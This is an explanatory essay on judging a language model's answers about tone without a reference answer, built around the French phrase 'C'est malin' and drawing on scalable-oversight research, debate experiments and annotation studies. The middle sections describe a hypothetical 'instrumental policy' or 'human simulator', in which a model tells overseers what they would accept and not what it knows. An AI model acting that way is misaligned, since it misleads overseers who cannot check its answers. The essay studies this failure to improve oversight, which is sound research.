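# Assessing a language model's judgements of tone without a ground-truth reference

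## Why looking up the words does not settle the tone

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. People use such models to translate, summarise and answer questions, including questions about tone, such as whether the writer is angry, whether a compliment is sincere, or whether a polite email is really a cold one. Someone who reads the language well and knows the situation can usually check the answer, but a dictionary and a grammar book are often not enough. The *overseer* is the person or group who must decide whether the model's answer is right. Overseers normally score answers against a *reference*, a trusted correct answer (also called "ground truth"). For tone, the overseer may have no reference and no way of making one.

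The French phrase *C'est malin* literally means "That's clever," but its tone depends on the situation. For example, Léa might say it to praise her brother when he fishes her keys out of a drain with a magnet on a string. If he later drops the keys down the same drain while juggling them to show off, she might say it again as a reproach.

The *literal meaning* of an utterance is what can be recovered with only a dictionary and a grammar: who did what, to whom, and when. It is the same in both scenes, since Léa calls something clever in each. *Tone* is the attitude an utterance conveys beyond its literal meaning, such as irony, warmth or contempt, and it is reversed between the two scenes. *Emotional stance* is how the speaker feels about the topic or the listener, as the utterance conveys it. After the blunder, Léa might be furious or trying not to laugh, and her remark would be ironic either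 way.

*Connotation* is the set of associations that distinguishes an individual word from others with a similar literal meaning. Tint, Sagar and colleagues (2026) give the pair "cheap" and "affordable" in *ExpressivityBench*. For example, a flat advertised as "cheap" and one advertised as "affordable" might have the same rent, but "cheap" also suggests poor quality.

Fluent readers can recognise tone, at least when the choices are very different, but the overseer with the dictionary lacks that fluency. Tint and colleagues asked students at Arizona State University, all fluent in English, to pick the tone of a line of dialogue from four options: cautionary, witty, apathetic or apologetic. On a scale where 0 means that a reader's choice gives no information about the dataset's own label and 1 means that it gives complete information, the students scored 0.97. For seven emotions in poems, they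 scored 0.24. The tone score somewhat overstates their ability, because the researchers had cut a list of more than twenty tones down to four that were as distinct as possible.

A good dictionary gives some information about tone. Larousse's *Traduction de malin*, a French–English entry, offers "cunning, crafty, shrewd" and "bright, clever, smart", then lists the exclamation *c'est malin !* with the label *ironique* and the translation "very clever !". An overseer who reads that far learns that the phrase can be a reproach, but the entry gives no guidance on when it is one. The phrase is praise if someone has just got the keys out of the drain and a reproach if they have just dropped them in, so an overseer who always applies the label, or always ignores it, will misread one of these cases. The English translation doesn't help, because "very clever!" can also be either.

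*L'antiphrase et l'ironie*, a guide from Quebec's French-language office (OQLF), describes *antiphrase* as the use of a word or phrase, often an approving one, in a sense contrary to its true meaning. Its examples include *Félicitations !* said to someone who has done something stupid and *Quelle générosité !* said about a miser. By that account, any word of praise could be used this way, so it would not be enough for lexicographers to flag *malin* as an exception.

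### Same thought, different colouring

Philosophers of language have long known that two sentences can match in literal content and still differ in a way that speakers care about. In his 1892 essay *Sense and Reference* (English translation 1948), the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to, the sense it expresses, and the "conception" it evokes in a particular hearer, meaning private images and feelings. Two expressions can differ in conception alone, and Frege placed what the translation calls "coloring and shading" at this level. He added that a translation should differ from its original only at this level. By this standard, a translator who keeps the thought but loses the colouring has done nothing wrong. An overseer who checks literal meaning is applying roughly the same standard.

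Frege's best-known example compares "This dog howled the whole night" with "This cur howled the whole night". *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring* (Sander, 2019) describes his view that swapping one word for the other does not change what the speaker asserts, whether it is true, or what follows from it. A literal check looks only at those things, so it misses the contempt in "cur".

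Frege also wrote that colouring is not objective and that each hearer must evoke it. If this means that colouring is private to each hearer, a model's answer about it cannot be right or wrong. The philosopher Michael Dummett made that reading standard, but Sander argues that it is a mistake. The passages that sound subjective concern poetry and art, while the link between "cur" and a low opinion of the dog is a convention of usage that speakers share. If Sander is right, somebody who reports that "cur" is a term of affection is wrong about English, and an overseer can reasonably want to catch the error.

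Sander also distinguishes colouring that sends a message from colouring that doesn't. In the French example, a speaker who calls an old friend *tu* instead of the formal *vous* is following a rule about whom one calls *tu*, not telling the friend anything. An overseer with a grammar book can spot the *tu* at once, but would be rash to report warmth on that basis.

Even people who hear a tone clearly have trouble putting it into other words. In *The expressive dimension*, the linguist Christopher Potts studied expressives, words such as "damn" and "bastard" that convey a speaker's attitude, and noted that speakers are "invariably hard-pressed to articulate what they mean". He calls this descriptive ineffability. Mildenberger's *Expressives, Majoratives, and Ineffability* illustrates it with "John is a damn bad lawyer" and "John is a very bad lawyer". The second is a close paraphrase of the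 first but loses some of what it communicates. In the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Expressive meaning*, Paul Kroeger points out that most dictionaries list the occasions on which people use "oops" instead of paraphrasing it.

Kroeger connects the difficulty of paraphrase with difficulty in translation, and gives an example. In 1993 the Malaysian prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, declined an invitation to a regional summit, and his Australian counterpart, Paul Keating, referred in public to "Dr Mahathir and any other recalcitrants". The Malaysian press translated "recalcitrant" with the idiom *keras kepala*, literally "hard headed". A dictionary check would have passed this translation, because the two expressions have much the same literal meaning (stubborn, defiant of authority). But the Malay idiom is used to scold a child or a subordinate, and relations between the countries suffered for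 a long time afterwards.

Some scholars doubt that ineffability marks out a special kind of meaning. *Descriptive ineffability reconsidered* (2016) argues that the words people struggle to paraphrase don't closely match the expressive ones, and that the struggle partly reflects differences in people's skill at explaining words, which experience shapes over a lifetime. If so, a model that has absorbed many explanations might paraphrase tone better than most speakers can. This wouldn't help the overseer much, because the overseer still couldn't check the paraphrase.

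A lexicographer can record the contempt in "cur" because the word carries it from sentence to sentence, but irony depends on the occasion. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Paul Grice imagines that X has betrayed a secret of A's to a business rival. Everyone present knows this, and A says "X is a fine friend." The audience can see that A doesn't believe what A said, and that A expects them to see it. Unless the remark is pointless, A must be trying to convey something else, most obviously that X is not a fine friend. Grice holds that to work this out, a hearer relies on the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the presumption that people in a conversation are cooperating, the context, background knowledge, and the belief that speaker and hearer share all of this. Of these, a dictionary supplies only the conventional meaning.

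An overseer who also looks up the neighbouring sentences can sometimes reason the same way. If the line before *C'est malin* says literally that the keys fell down a drain, irony is a fair guess. But Grice's reasoning yields only a proposition, "that was not clever", which doesn't specify the tone. *Attitude Expression in Irony* (Garmendia, 2018) reports that theorists of irony agree that an ironic speaker always expresses some attitude. Grice seems to have thought the attitude was always negative, but most later theorists don't go that far. So an overseer who correctly detects irony still doesn't know whether Léa is being contemptuous or affectionate, which is probably what the person asking about tone wanted to find out.

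### From Klingon to French

In 2020 Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), posed a problem about machines based on a gap of this kind. Suppose we have plenty of text in English and in an alien language, Klingon, but no passage in both languages and no bilingual speaker. A model is trained on both until it writes each fluently. In some sense it has learned a great deal about what Klingon sentences mean, and we would like it to explain this to an English speaker, including where it is unsure. It might say that a phrase is an idiom for great uncertainty, or that a word names a small animal, perhaps something like a frog. The problem is what to reward during training so that the model explains as well as it can. Christiano had no answer he was confident in, but he tentatively suggested a second, "helper" model whose explanations a person would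 use to predict the next Klingon word.

Saying that a model "knows" something here means that the information shapes its predictions. Suppose Léa appears again, this time in a French novel. The brother's next line is likely to be a boast after the rescue and an excuse after the blunder. To predict both lines well, a model has to treat the two remarks differently. But the task doesn't require it to connect that difference with the English word "ironic", or to mention the difference when asked.

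In 2021, Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* moved the problem to French. The model is now something like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and it predicts both English and French sentences without having seen a large set of translations. People want to ask it English questions about French sentences. Christiano sorts these questions into three kinds: grammar, such as why a certain verb form would be an error; definitions, such as what *défendre* means in a given sentence; and tone, such as whether the speaker seems angry or sad about the topic. The overseers can look up grammar in a textbook and definitions in a dictionary, but to judge tone they can only study the literal meanings.

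Christiano lays the situation out as a grid with columns for grammar, definitions and tone. The upper row records whether the model uses that kind of knowledge to predict text, and all three columns get a tick because the original training rewarded prediction. The lower row records whether the model answers questions accurately. Grammar and definitions get ticks there too, because overseers can check those answers and correct the model until it does well. Tone gets a question mark, because nobody knows whether training that produces the other five ticks will also make the model answer accurately about tone. He credits the picture to a talk by the AI researcher John Schulman, who had suggested that a model may be more likely to generalise when doing so amounts to filling in a missing cell like this.

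French is only a test case, and it is useful because bilingual speakers can stay silent about tone during training and mark the answers afterwards. Christiano doubted that grammar, definitions and tone were the best categories to use. He ultimately cared about a grid with columns for questions that people can answer quickly, questions that take them careful thought, questions that careful people get wrong but a really thorough analysis gets right, and questions that people never get right. In the French version, tone stands in for that last column.

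### Knowing the tone and not reporting it

One reason the sixth cell might stay empty, even though the model has the knowledge, is that the model may not have learned what kind of answer people want. It has practised only on questions about grammar and definitions, so it may treat a question about tone as another request for a definition. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, the overseer asks whether the author is angry or sad, and the model replies that *en colère* means "angry". Anyone can see that this doesn't answer the question. If the model replied that the word *fin* makes sadness likelier than anger, that would be the kind of answer the overseer wanted, but the overseer still couldn't tell whether it was true. Christiano proposes training the model to give at least plausible answers about tone, which would remove the first kind of reply but leave the second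 kind unexamined.

The other reason is more worrying. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, also from 2021, Christiano contrasts two policies a model might learn from a set of questions that people can reliably answer. The *intended policy* is to answer honestly, to the best of the model's ability, and the *instrumental policy* is to give whatever answer the training process will score well. In its simplest form, the instrumental policy is to predict what a human would answer. The two policies produce nearly the same answers on questions the overseer can check, but on questions the overseer can't check, the instrumental policy produces whatever the overseer would accept.

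In the *C'est malin* example, a model's answer can depend mostly on the overseer's dictionary and have little to do with what Léa meant. Suppose the overseer has a pocket dictionary that lists only "clever" for *malin*. The overseer would take Léa's remark after the blunder for a compliment, so a model following the instrumental policy will answer that she is pleased, even while its own predictions for the next line of the story lean heavily towards an excuse from her brother. If the overseer has Larousse instead, the same model may call every *C'est malin* ironic, including the one after the rescue.

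The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses the terms "human simulator" and "direct translator" for the same contrast. In its example, a diamond is still on its pedestal in one world and gone in another, but the observations available to a human are identical. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second. Léa's two remarks are a small example of the same problem, because the dictionary entry an overseer looks up is the same both times.

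Christiano gives two reasons why training might favour the instrumental policy. First, overseers make mistakes, and where the training answers contain predictable errors, a model that reproduces them scores better than one that reports the truth. Second, a model that already has to predict people can use the same machinery to predict what an overseer will accept, whereas turning its own knowledge into plain statements may require machinery it doesn't yet have. A reader's summary posted under *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes another route, which also applies to tone. The model might first convert its knowledge into terms people use and then work out its answer from the converted version, losing whatever the conversion left out. With *C'est malin*, it would translate the phrase as "That's clever" and then judge the tone of the English.

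Optimists argue that honest answering is the simpler thing to learn, because the model already has the knowledge and the language and only needs an uncomplicated way of connecting them. Christiano reported that a large share of the optimists he had talked to in machine learning expected to find some strategy that makes smart enough models generalise this way, while many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the project. His own view in 2021 was in between. He expected the instrumental policy to become a severe problem eventually, but not in systems like GPT-3, where he thought more mundane failures would appear first. Models have become far more capable since then, so his reassurance about systems like GPT-3 applies less to current models than his warning does.

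### Ratings and debate

The usual way to get a model to answer well is to have people compare its answers and to train it towards the ones they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano objected in 2020 that a person who doesn't know Klingon can't judge which of two English explanations of a Klingon sentence is better.

An overseer with only a pocket dictionary can still fill in the form, but the ratings will measure how well each account matches the dictionary. Given two accounts of Léa's remark after the blunder, one saying she is pleased and the other saying she is annoyed and speaking ironically, the overseer will choose the first because it matches the dictionary. Training then pushes the model away from the correct reading. Adding more raters doesn't help if they all use the same dictionary, because they will err in the same direction and averaging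 won't remove the error. Hiring bilingual raters solves the problem for French, but Christiano replied that models will increasingly have knowledge that didn't come from any human, and in those cases there will be no qualified rater to hire.

Debate looks more promising. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers and try to expose the flaws in each other's case, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The argument is meant to narrow with each round to a small point that the judge can check alone. In theory, if both sides play optimally, a judge with modest computing power can settle questions far too hard for it to solve unaided.

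Christiano's counterexample is the Klingon word *qapla*. One debater claims that it means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". The judge can't break this question into smaller ones that are easier to check. The debaters can quote passages that contain the word, but each passage is weak evidence, so the case depends on many of them together. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical passage is 1.1 times as probable if the word means "great success" as it would be otherwise. A judge who starts at even odds would be about 52 per cent confident in "great success" after one passage and about 62 per cent after five. Fifty independent passages would bring the odds to more than 100 to 1, but no judge will read fifty, and the opposing debater will quote passages that favour the other meaning.

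To interpret any one passage, the debaters have to agree on what the rest of it means, which may be no easier than settling the original dispute. A debater may also be unable to produce the evidence. Someone who speaks Spanish and English doesn't remember the thousands of sentences that gave them their feel for a particular word, and we have no reason to assume that a model can list its sources either.

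One reader of the argument suggested repairing it by having each debater write a complete English–Klingon dictionary. The judge would then decide which dictionary helps more in understanding a randomly drawn Klingon passage. This does pool the weak evidence. The objections were that running such debates repeatedly would cost too much, and that most knowledge of a language doesn't fit in a dictionary (a person translating Spanish with a dictionary is a mediocre translator). For tone, the second objection seems decisive, for the reasons already given in discussing *C'est malin*.

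Researchers who work on debate have taken the counterexample seriously. The method requires honest debaters to express what they know in a reasonably compact argument that holds up under attack. That looks doubtful for unsupervised translation, though such cases may be fairly rare. In *Debate update*, Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano later described a related problem they call obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long, complicated case for a wrong answer and neither side can find the faulty step.

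Debate has worked better in experiments on other material than these arguments might suggest. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used weaker language models as judges of stronger ones. Debate beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge did not have. Results were mixed on tasks without that gap in information, which included mathematics, coding and logic. Earlier trials with human debaters had also produced conflicting results, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The team behind a favourable 2023 trial attributed its result to longer debates, a judge who could not read the story at all, and the judge's freedom to ask questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies the case closest to training, where a weak judge has to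 reward a stronger model's answer. It also cites a study of four oversight games in which debate did best of the protocols, though all of them did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

Debate succeeded most clearly when a debater could quote a line and the judge could read it. A quoted line of Klingon doesn't help a judge who knows no Klingon, and a judge reading French with a dictionary is somewhere in between. A debater arguing that Léa is being ironic can point to the keys, the drain and her brother's excuse, all of which the judge can look up, so debate might well catch a complete reversal from praise to reproach. It would have much more trouble distinguishing contempt from affection, where the dispute starts to resemble the one over great success and minor success.

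Nobody in the 2024 comparison asked a judge that kind of question. The experimenters could measure their judges' accuracy because they already had the right answers. To do the same for *C'est malin*, someone would first have to decide whose answer to treat as correct: Léa's, her brother's, or that of a neighbour who overheard.

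## Deciding what would make an answer about tone correct

Suppose Léa's brother drops the keys down the drain while she is at work and texts to tell her. She thinks it's funny and teases him by replying *C'est malin.* He sees the two words and the full stop and decides that she is furious. Most of the friends he shows the message to agree. A French teacher would call it a stock ironic reproach that people use for both trivial and serious blunders. A language model asked for the tone might answer "affectionate", which is correct about what Léa meant, "angry", which is correct about how her brother and most of his friends read the message, or "reproachful", which is correct about what the phrase conventionally expresses.

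Before scoring a model's judgements of tone, an evaluator has to choose what counts as correct. The standard could be what the speaker felt or intended, what listeners typically perceive, or what the wording conventionally conveys in the speaker's community.

| Target | Correct answer for Léa's message | Who can supply it | Uses it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker felt or intended | Affectionate teasing | Léa | Following a patient's moods; deciding whether to apologise |
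| What listeners typically perceive | Anger | A sample of the people likely to read it | Checking a draft before sending it; moderating abuse |
| What the wording conventionally conveys | Ironic reproach, of no particular strength | Fluent members of the community, or careful descriptions of their usage | Teaching the language; comparing a translation with its original |

Feeling and intention share a row because Léa is the person to ask about both, but they can differ too. She might be furious and still word her reply as a joke because her brother is already upset. A program that tracks patients' moods should report the fury. Her brother would want to know about both the fury and the joke when deciding what to write back.

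Experimenters can easily choose what counts as correct without noticing. In Christiano's proposed French experiment, the questions about tone concern the author, but bilingual speakers mark the answers. Unless they know the author, their marks measure how well the model predicts readers' judgements. A model that correctly detected anger behind a polite sentence would lose points if the bilingual speakers had missed it.

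### How often readers miss what the author meant

A *first-party label* comes from a text's author or speaker, and a *third-party label* comes from another reader or listener, human or model. Third-party labels are easier to collect, because anyone who can read the text can supply them, and most datasets for emotion recognition use them. Several research groups have collected both kinds for the same texts, so we can check how well third-party labels substitute for first-party ones.

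Sarcasm is the simplest case, since there are only two labels. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted. The users also had to explain what made the first tweet sarcastic and rephrase it so that it wasn't. One user had tweeted thanks to a writer for being "so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings". The user explained that the writer had accused them, in front of a large audience, of lying about leaving for Singapore straight afterwards. A stranger has little chance of knowing this from the tweet.

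Three outside readers labelled each tweet in the comparison, and the majority decided. Of 459 tweets, readers and authors both called 61 sarcastic and both called 322 non-sarcastic, and they disagreed about the other 76. That is 83 per cent agreement, which sounds respectable until one notices that most of it comes from tweets with no sarcasm to find. Researchers therefore tend to report a score called F1, which gives no credit for shared "no" answers. It combines *precision*, the share of the readers' "sarcastic" labels that the authors confirm, with *recall*, the share of the authors' sarcastic tweets that the readers catch:

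F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is twice the number of shared "yes" labels, divided by that same figure plus the number of disagreements. Here it is 122 / (122 + 76), or 0.62. A perfect match would score 1.

The sarcasm detectors of the time did much worse than the readers. Their F1 scores had reached 0.87 on older datasets, which took their labels from hashtags or outside readers, but none got above 0.36 on the tweet authors' own labels. Part of the drop may come from the new dataset's smaller share of sarcastic tweets, which tends to lower F1. Those detectors are long out of date, so the 0.36 is weak evidence about current models, but the drop does suggest that a system can score well against one target and badly against another. Authors' labels and readers' labels also seem to depend on different things. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived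 Sarcasm* (2019), an author's past tweets helped to predict sarcasm that the author had marked with a hashtag, but not whether outsiders would perceive any.

Emotions have more labels, and one text may deserve several. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users in the United States submit 729 of their own posts and tick every emotion they believed each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". The researchers then gave each post to three readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, three who differed on at least two of these, and five language models from 2024. They took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the writer's own labels using macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each emotion so that rare emotions count as much as common ones. Readers from the writer's own demographic group scored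 0.32, the other readers 0.28 and the models 0.40.

The models led because their recall was higher. Averaged over the emotions, it was 0.50, against 0.29 for the readers from the author's own group, while precision was 0.38 for both. So the models found more of the emotions the authors had ticked, but their ticks were no more likely than those readers' to match the authors'. The models also had an advantage in pooling five votes instead of three.

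Some of the errors were near misses, such as "joy" for "excitement". When Li and colleagues merged the list into seven broad groups, the scores rose to 0.47, 0.45 and 0.54, which still leaves a lot of disagreement about basic emotions. Some posts contained very few clues to how the author felt. For example, one author introduced a pet dove called Toki, added a smiley, and ticked love, excitement and optimism.

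Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) ran a larger and more recent test in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, using 7,200 posts with images by 1,101 authors. They asked the authors separately which emotion an event had caused and which emotion they had expressed in their post about it. Readers then tried to infer the authors' answers for 1,440 of the posts. With only six emotions to choose from, a single reader scored 0.47 on the expressed emotion and a majority of three readers scored 0.48. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general-purpose model, scored 0.49. CLIP, an older image-and-text model, scored 0.51, but the researchers had trained it on authors' labels for the other posts, so it could have learned how authors use the labels.

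Neither experiment tested models close to the strongest of late 2026, which may well do better. But there must be a limit, because even a perfect reader can't recover what the author left out. Bagdon and colleagues found that readers needed to understand the triggering event to get the emotion right, much as Léa's friends would need to know about the drain.

The readers in that experiment agreed with one another more than they agreed with the author. Comparing one reader with another gave an F1 of 0.57. For joy, the F1 was 0.82 between readers but 0.58 between readers and the author. So readers often share an impression that the author doesn't. They might all see joy in a post that the author thought of as expressing surprise. Adding readers doesn't correct a shared impression, which would explain why the majority vote gained only 0.01. Agreement among raters therefore doesn't measure their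 accuracy about the author, although with further assumptions you can sometimes estimate one from the other.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found low agreement between the emotions that participants in live customer-service chats reported and the labels that outside annotators chose, even though the annotators could follow the whole exchange. Agreement averaged about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

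### Hearing the voice

People often blame the lack of intonation when a written message is misunderstood. In *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (2005), Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues had students send each other serious and sarcastic statements. The senders expected their partners to recognise the tone nearly 80 per cent of the time. Partners who heard the statements were right about three quarters of the time, but those who read them by email were right little more than half the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The psychologists' explanation is that senders "hear" their intended intonation when they reread the message and find it hard to imagine the message without it.

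This matters for first-party labels too. Li and colleagues asked authors which emotions their posts *expressed*, and an author who can't help hearing the intended tone may answer with what they meant, whether or not the post conveys it. The results are therefore best read as comparing readers' judgements with what authors believed they had expressed. They don't directly show what the authors felt, although Li and colleagues often describe their subject as authors' private states.

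Hearing the voice helps with sarcasm, but it may not help much with identifying what a speaker feels. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on podcast speech rated by outside listeners, then tested them on other recordings whose speakers had rated themselves. The ratings covered *valence*, from negative to positive, and *activation*, from calm to excited. The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

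On a collection of unscripted monologues, the audio model scored 0.48 for activation against listeners' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. So the model could barely predict how excited people said they were from how excited they sounded. Valence was easier to predict, with most models scoring around 0.3 against the speakers' ratings.

Valence scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the speaker talked about something personally significant. If this result holds, an evaluator could trust outside labels more for an argument about lost keys than for small talk. But a language model, gpt-oss-20B, classified which passages were significant and also got the best score (0.8). The researchers checked a tenth of its classifications by hand for obvious errors and recommended expert ratings as a next step.

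### Is the author always right?

Most of these comparisons treat the author's label as the truth, and there is a good case for doing so. Only Léa felt her own amusement, and self-report is still a standard way for psychologists to study felt emotion. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) add in *Fluent but Unfeeling* that people who describe their feelings spontaneously, in their own words, aren't constrained by a researcher's list of options. The case is stronger for intentions, because people are sarcastic on purpose, and Léa knows better than her brother whether she was trying to tease him.

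Some first-party labels, however, look wrong. Li and colleagues checked the labels that authors gave their own posts and judged that 9.2 per cent had no reasonable justification in the post. Many authors had also ticked "neutral" for posts with clear signs of emotion. They may have been rushing through a paid survey or have written heated words in a calm mood, and the data don't show which. The researchers kept the suspicious labels because nobody else can verify what an author felt.

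Speakers' reports of their own feelings also depend on when they are asked. El-Tawil and colleagues used two collections with self-ratings. In the monologues, speakers rated themselves immediately after talking, and their agreement with outside listeners was only 0.30 for valence and −0.04 for activation. In the acted conversations, speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, and agreement was 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for activation. Acting probably accounts for some of the difference, since actors try to make emotions visible. But people watching themselves are also partly observers, so it would be odd to treat both kinds of self-report as simply the truth about the feeling.

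People can also be mistaken about their feelings, or unwilling to admit them. If Léa says she isn't angry while slamming cupboard doors, her brother may have better evidence of her mood than her own word. Even researchers who favour first-party labels give outsiders some say. Oprea and Magdy had a trained linguist read each author's explanation and remove the sarcastic tweets whose explanations were unclear or unjustified. Together with their other quality checks, this reduced the number of sarcastic tweets from 1,236 to 777.

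Experts asked to settle doubtful cases may not prefer the word a writer chose for their own emotion. Shu and colleagues collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people had named their own emotions, in phrases such as "I feel" followed by an emotion word. They then hid the word and had language models guess it. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, found the exact word 36 per cent of the time when given four similar posts as examples. For 213 posts where the model's word differed substantially from the author's, three emotion experts chose the better fit without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89. They found both equally good for 5, and all three gave different answers for the remaining 22.

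In cases picked because the model had missed the author's word, the experts chose the model's word slightly more often than the author's. This may mean only that the posts left both words open and the experts chose almost at random, rather than that the model names people's feelings slightly better than they do themselves. The experts' agreement with one another was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they chose the author's word, their most common reason was that it fitted the rest of the post, while they more often chose the model's word for being specific or matching a textbook definition. Either way, experts like these would make a poor reference for what the author felt, because they would often mark the author's own word wrong.

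So authors are the best available source on what they intended, and a good but fallible source on what they felt, especially some time later. Kruger's findings about senders suggest that the author is one of the worst people to ask how a message comes across to others.

### Which readers, and whose conventions?

Someone who chooses listeners' perceptions as the target must also specify which listeners. Oprea and Magdy describe an earlier study in which Indian annotators, all trained linguists, relabelled tweets that Americans had already labelled for sarcasm. Indians and Americans disagreed with each other more than annotators of the same nationality did. Neither group labelled badly, so a company that wants to know how people in Mumbai will react to its jokes should ask people who live there.

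Conventions also vary between communities. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) imagine asking raters whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American might say no, because it is an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater might recall its use as a slur in the Second World War and say yes. Sander's point that "cur" is a term of contempt by shared convention still stands, but the convention belongs to a particular community, and the evaluator has to name that community.

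Naming the community doesn't remove every doubt. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, trained 24 linguistics students to label evaluative language in TED talks as expressing an emotion, judging a person's behaviour or character, or assessing a thing. When one speaker said "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student labelled this an assessment of the years and another a judgement of people. The researchers favour the first answer because the sentence is about years, but they concede that the speaker may also be implying a judgement of why things are as they are.

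The same researchers trained a language model on this task until it reached an F1 of 0.77. They used the labels of one senior linguist as the reference. The linguist was experienced with the scheme but not a native speaker of English. A high score against these labels shows that the model can apply the scheme much as this linguist does. For the weird hundred years, a label that matches the linguist's may still not be correct, since another careful linguist could defend the other label.

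### When several readings are acceptable

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a single rater could reasonably regard more than one rating of the same item as correct. In ordinary disagreement, each rater has one answer and the answers differ.

Indeterminacy can come from ambiguity, where the rater lacks information, as when someone sees only *C'est malin* and knows nothing about the keys. Extra context can clear this up. Indeterminacy can also come from vagueness, where the concept has no sharp boundary. Extra context doesn't remove vagueness, because a rater who knows the whole story may still be unsure how much irritation counts as "angry".

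Most rating tasks use *forced choice*, where each rater must pick exactly one option. The alternative is to ask for a *response set*, which contains every option the rater thinks could reasonably apply. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose ten French speakers read Léa's text message and must call it either "annoyed" or "teasing", and nine choose "annoyed". An evaluator would normally record "annoyed" as the reference and mark "teasing" wrong.

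Now suppose the same ten people tick every reading that fits, with the results shown for group A below. Group B is a second set of ten raters whose forced-choice votes matched group A's.

| | Tick only "annoyed" | Tick only "teasing" | Tick both | Forced votes for "teasing" | Raters who accept "teasing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Group B | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In group A, seven people out of ten accept the teasing reading, but it got only one vote because all six who accept both readings chose "annoyed" when forced to pick one, perhaps because it came to mind first. In group B, hardly anyone accepts the teasing reading. Both groups voted nine to one for "annoyed", so nobody could tell from the votes which group had cast them. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the task has a separate option for every combination of acceptable answers,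 infinitely many patterns of response sets are compatible with the same forced-choice votes.

This affects the choice of a *judge model*, a language model that grades the answers of other models. Evaluators usually pick the judge that agrees best with human labels. Suppose judge X accepts only "annoyed", while judge Y accepts both readings but says "teasing" when forced to choose. When the judges must choose one reading, X matches group A's majority and Y doesn't. To compare response sets, evaluators can take the share of raters who accept each reading (0.9 for "annoyed" and 0.7 for "teasing"), subtract it from the judge's answer (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected), square the differences and add them up. The result is (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.7)² = 0.50 for X and (1 − 0.9)² + (1 − 0.7)² = 0.10 for Y. A lower figure means a closer match, so by this measure Y is much better than X at judging how these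 ten people read the message.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters in 11 existing rating tasks, on properties such as fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. The published version of their paper, which compared nine commercial models as judges, reports that selection by forced-choice agreement could yield a judge as much as 31 per cent worse than selection by response sets. In an earlier version, with eight candidates, Mistral Small was the best judge on the toxicity task when scored against response sets, but came seventh under forced choice. Forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, although its decisions about what to filter out were 30 per cent less consistent with the human ones.

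These figures need some care because the existing datasets contained only forced choices, with no response sets from people. The researchers therefore had to assume how often a rater who gave one answer would also have accepted the other. In group A, six of the nine people who voted "annoyed" would have done so, or 67 per cent. The researchers tried a range of values based on the models' behaviour, and for fluency the estimates ran from 10 to 53 per cent depending on the model. When the rate was no higher than roughly 20 or 30 per cent, comparing the whole spread of forced votes instead of just the winner worked almost as well as using response sets. None of the 11 tasks was about irony or warmth, so the size of the problem for tone is unknown. The "C'est malin" example suggests that it could be large for short messages without context.

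Response sets have drawbacks. Raters have more work to do because they must consider every option, and a careless rater or model can tick everything. The squared-difference score discourages this by penalising a judge for accepting readings that few people accept. The simpler rule in the 2024 paper by Guerdan and colleagues counts an answer as correct if it matches any acceptable response. Under that rule, "annoyed" and "teasing" would both be correct for group A, and a model that identified only the obvious reading would get full marks. The title of *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) suggests the same weakness, since a model can pick the usual label without capturing how unsure people are about it.

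The readers' response sets show which readings the message allows, but Léa may have meant only one of them. If most readers accept both "annoyed" and "teasing", a model asked what she meant should give its best guess and say that the other reading is possible. She may also have been both annoyed and amused. In Li and colleagues' study, authors labelled their own posts and chose two or more emotions for about 62 per cent of those they didn't label neutral, so making authors choose a single label would distort their reports too.

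Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing indeterminacy from the task where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions to use it when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. For tone, the question should also state exactly what is being judged. Léa is the person to ask whether she was angry, but a survey could answer "Would most French adults who saw only this message think that she was angry?", and her own opinion would count for no more than anyone else's.

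## Trying the method first in a language the evaluators know

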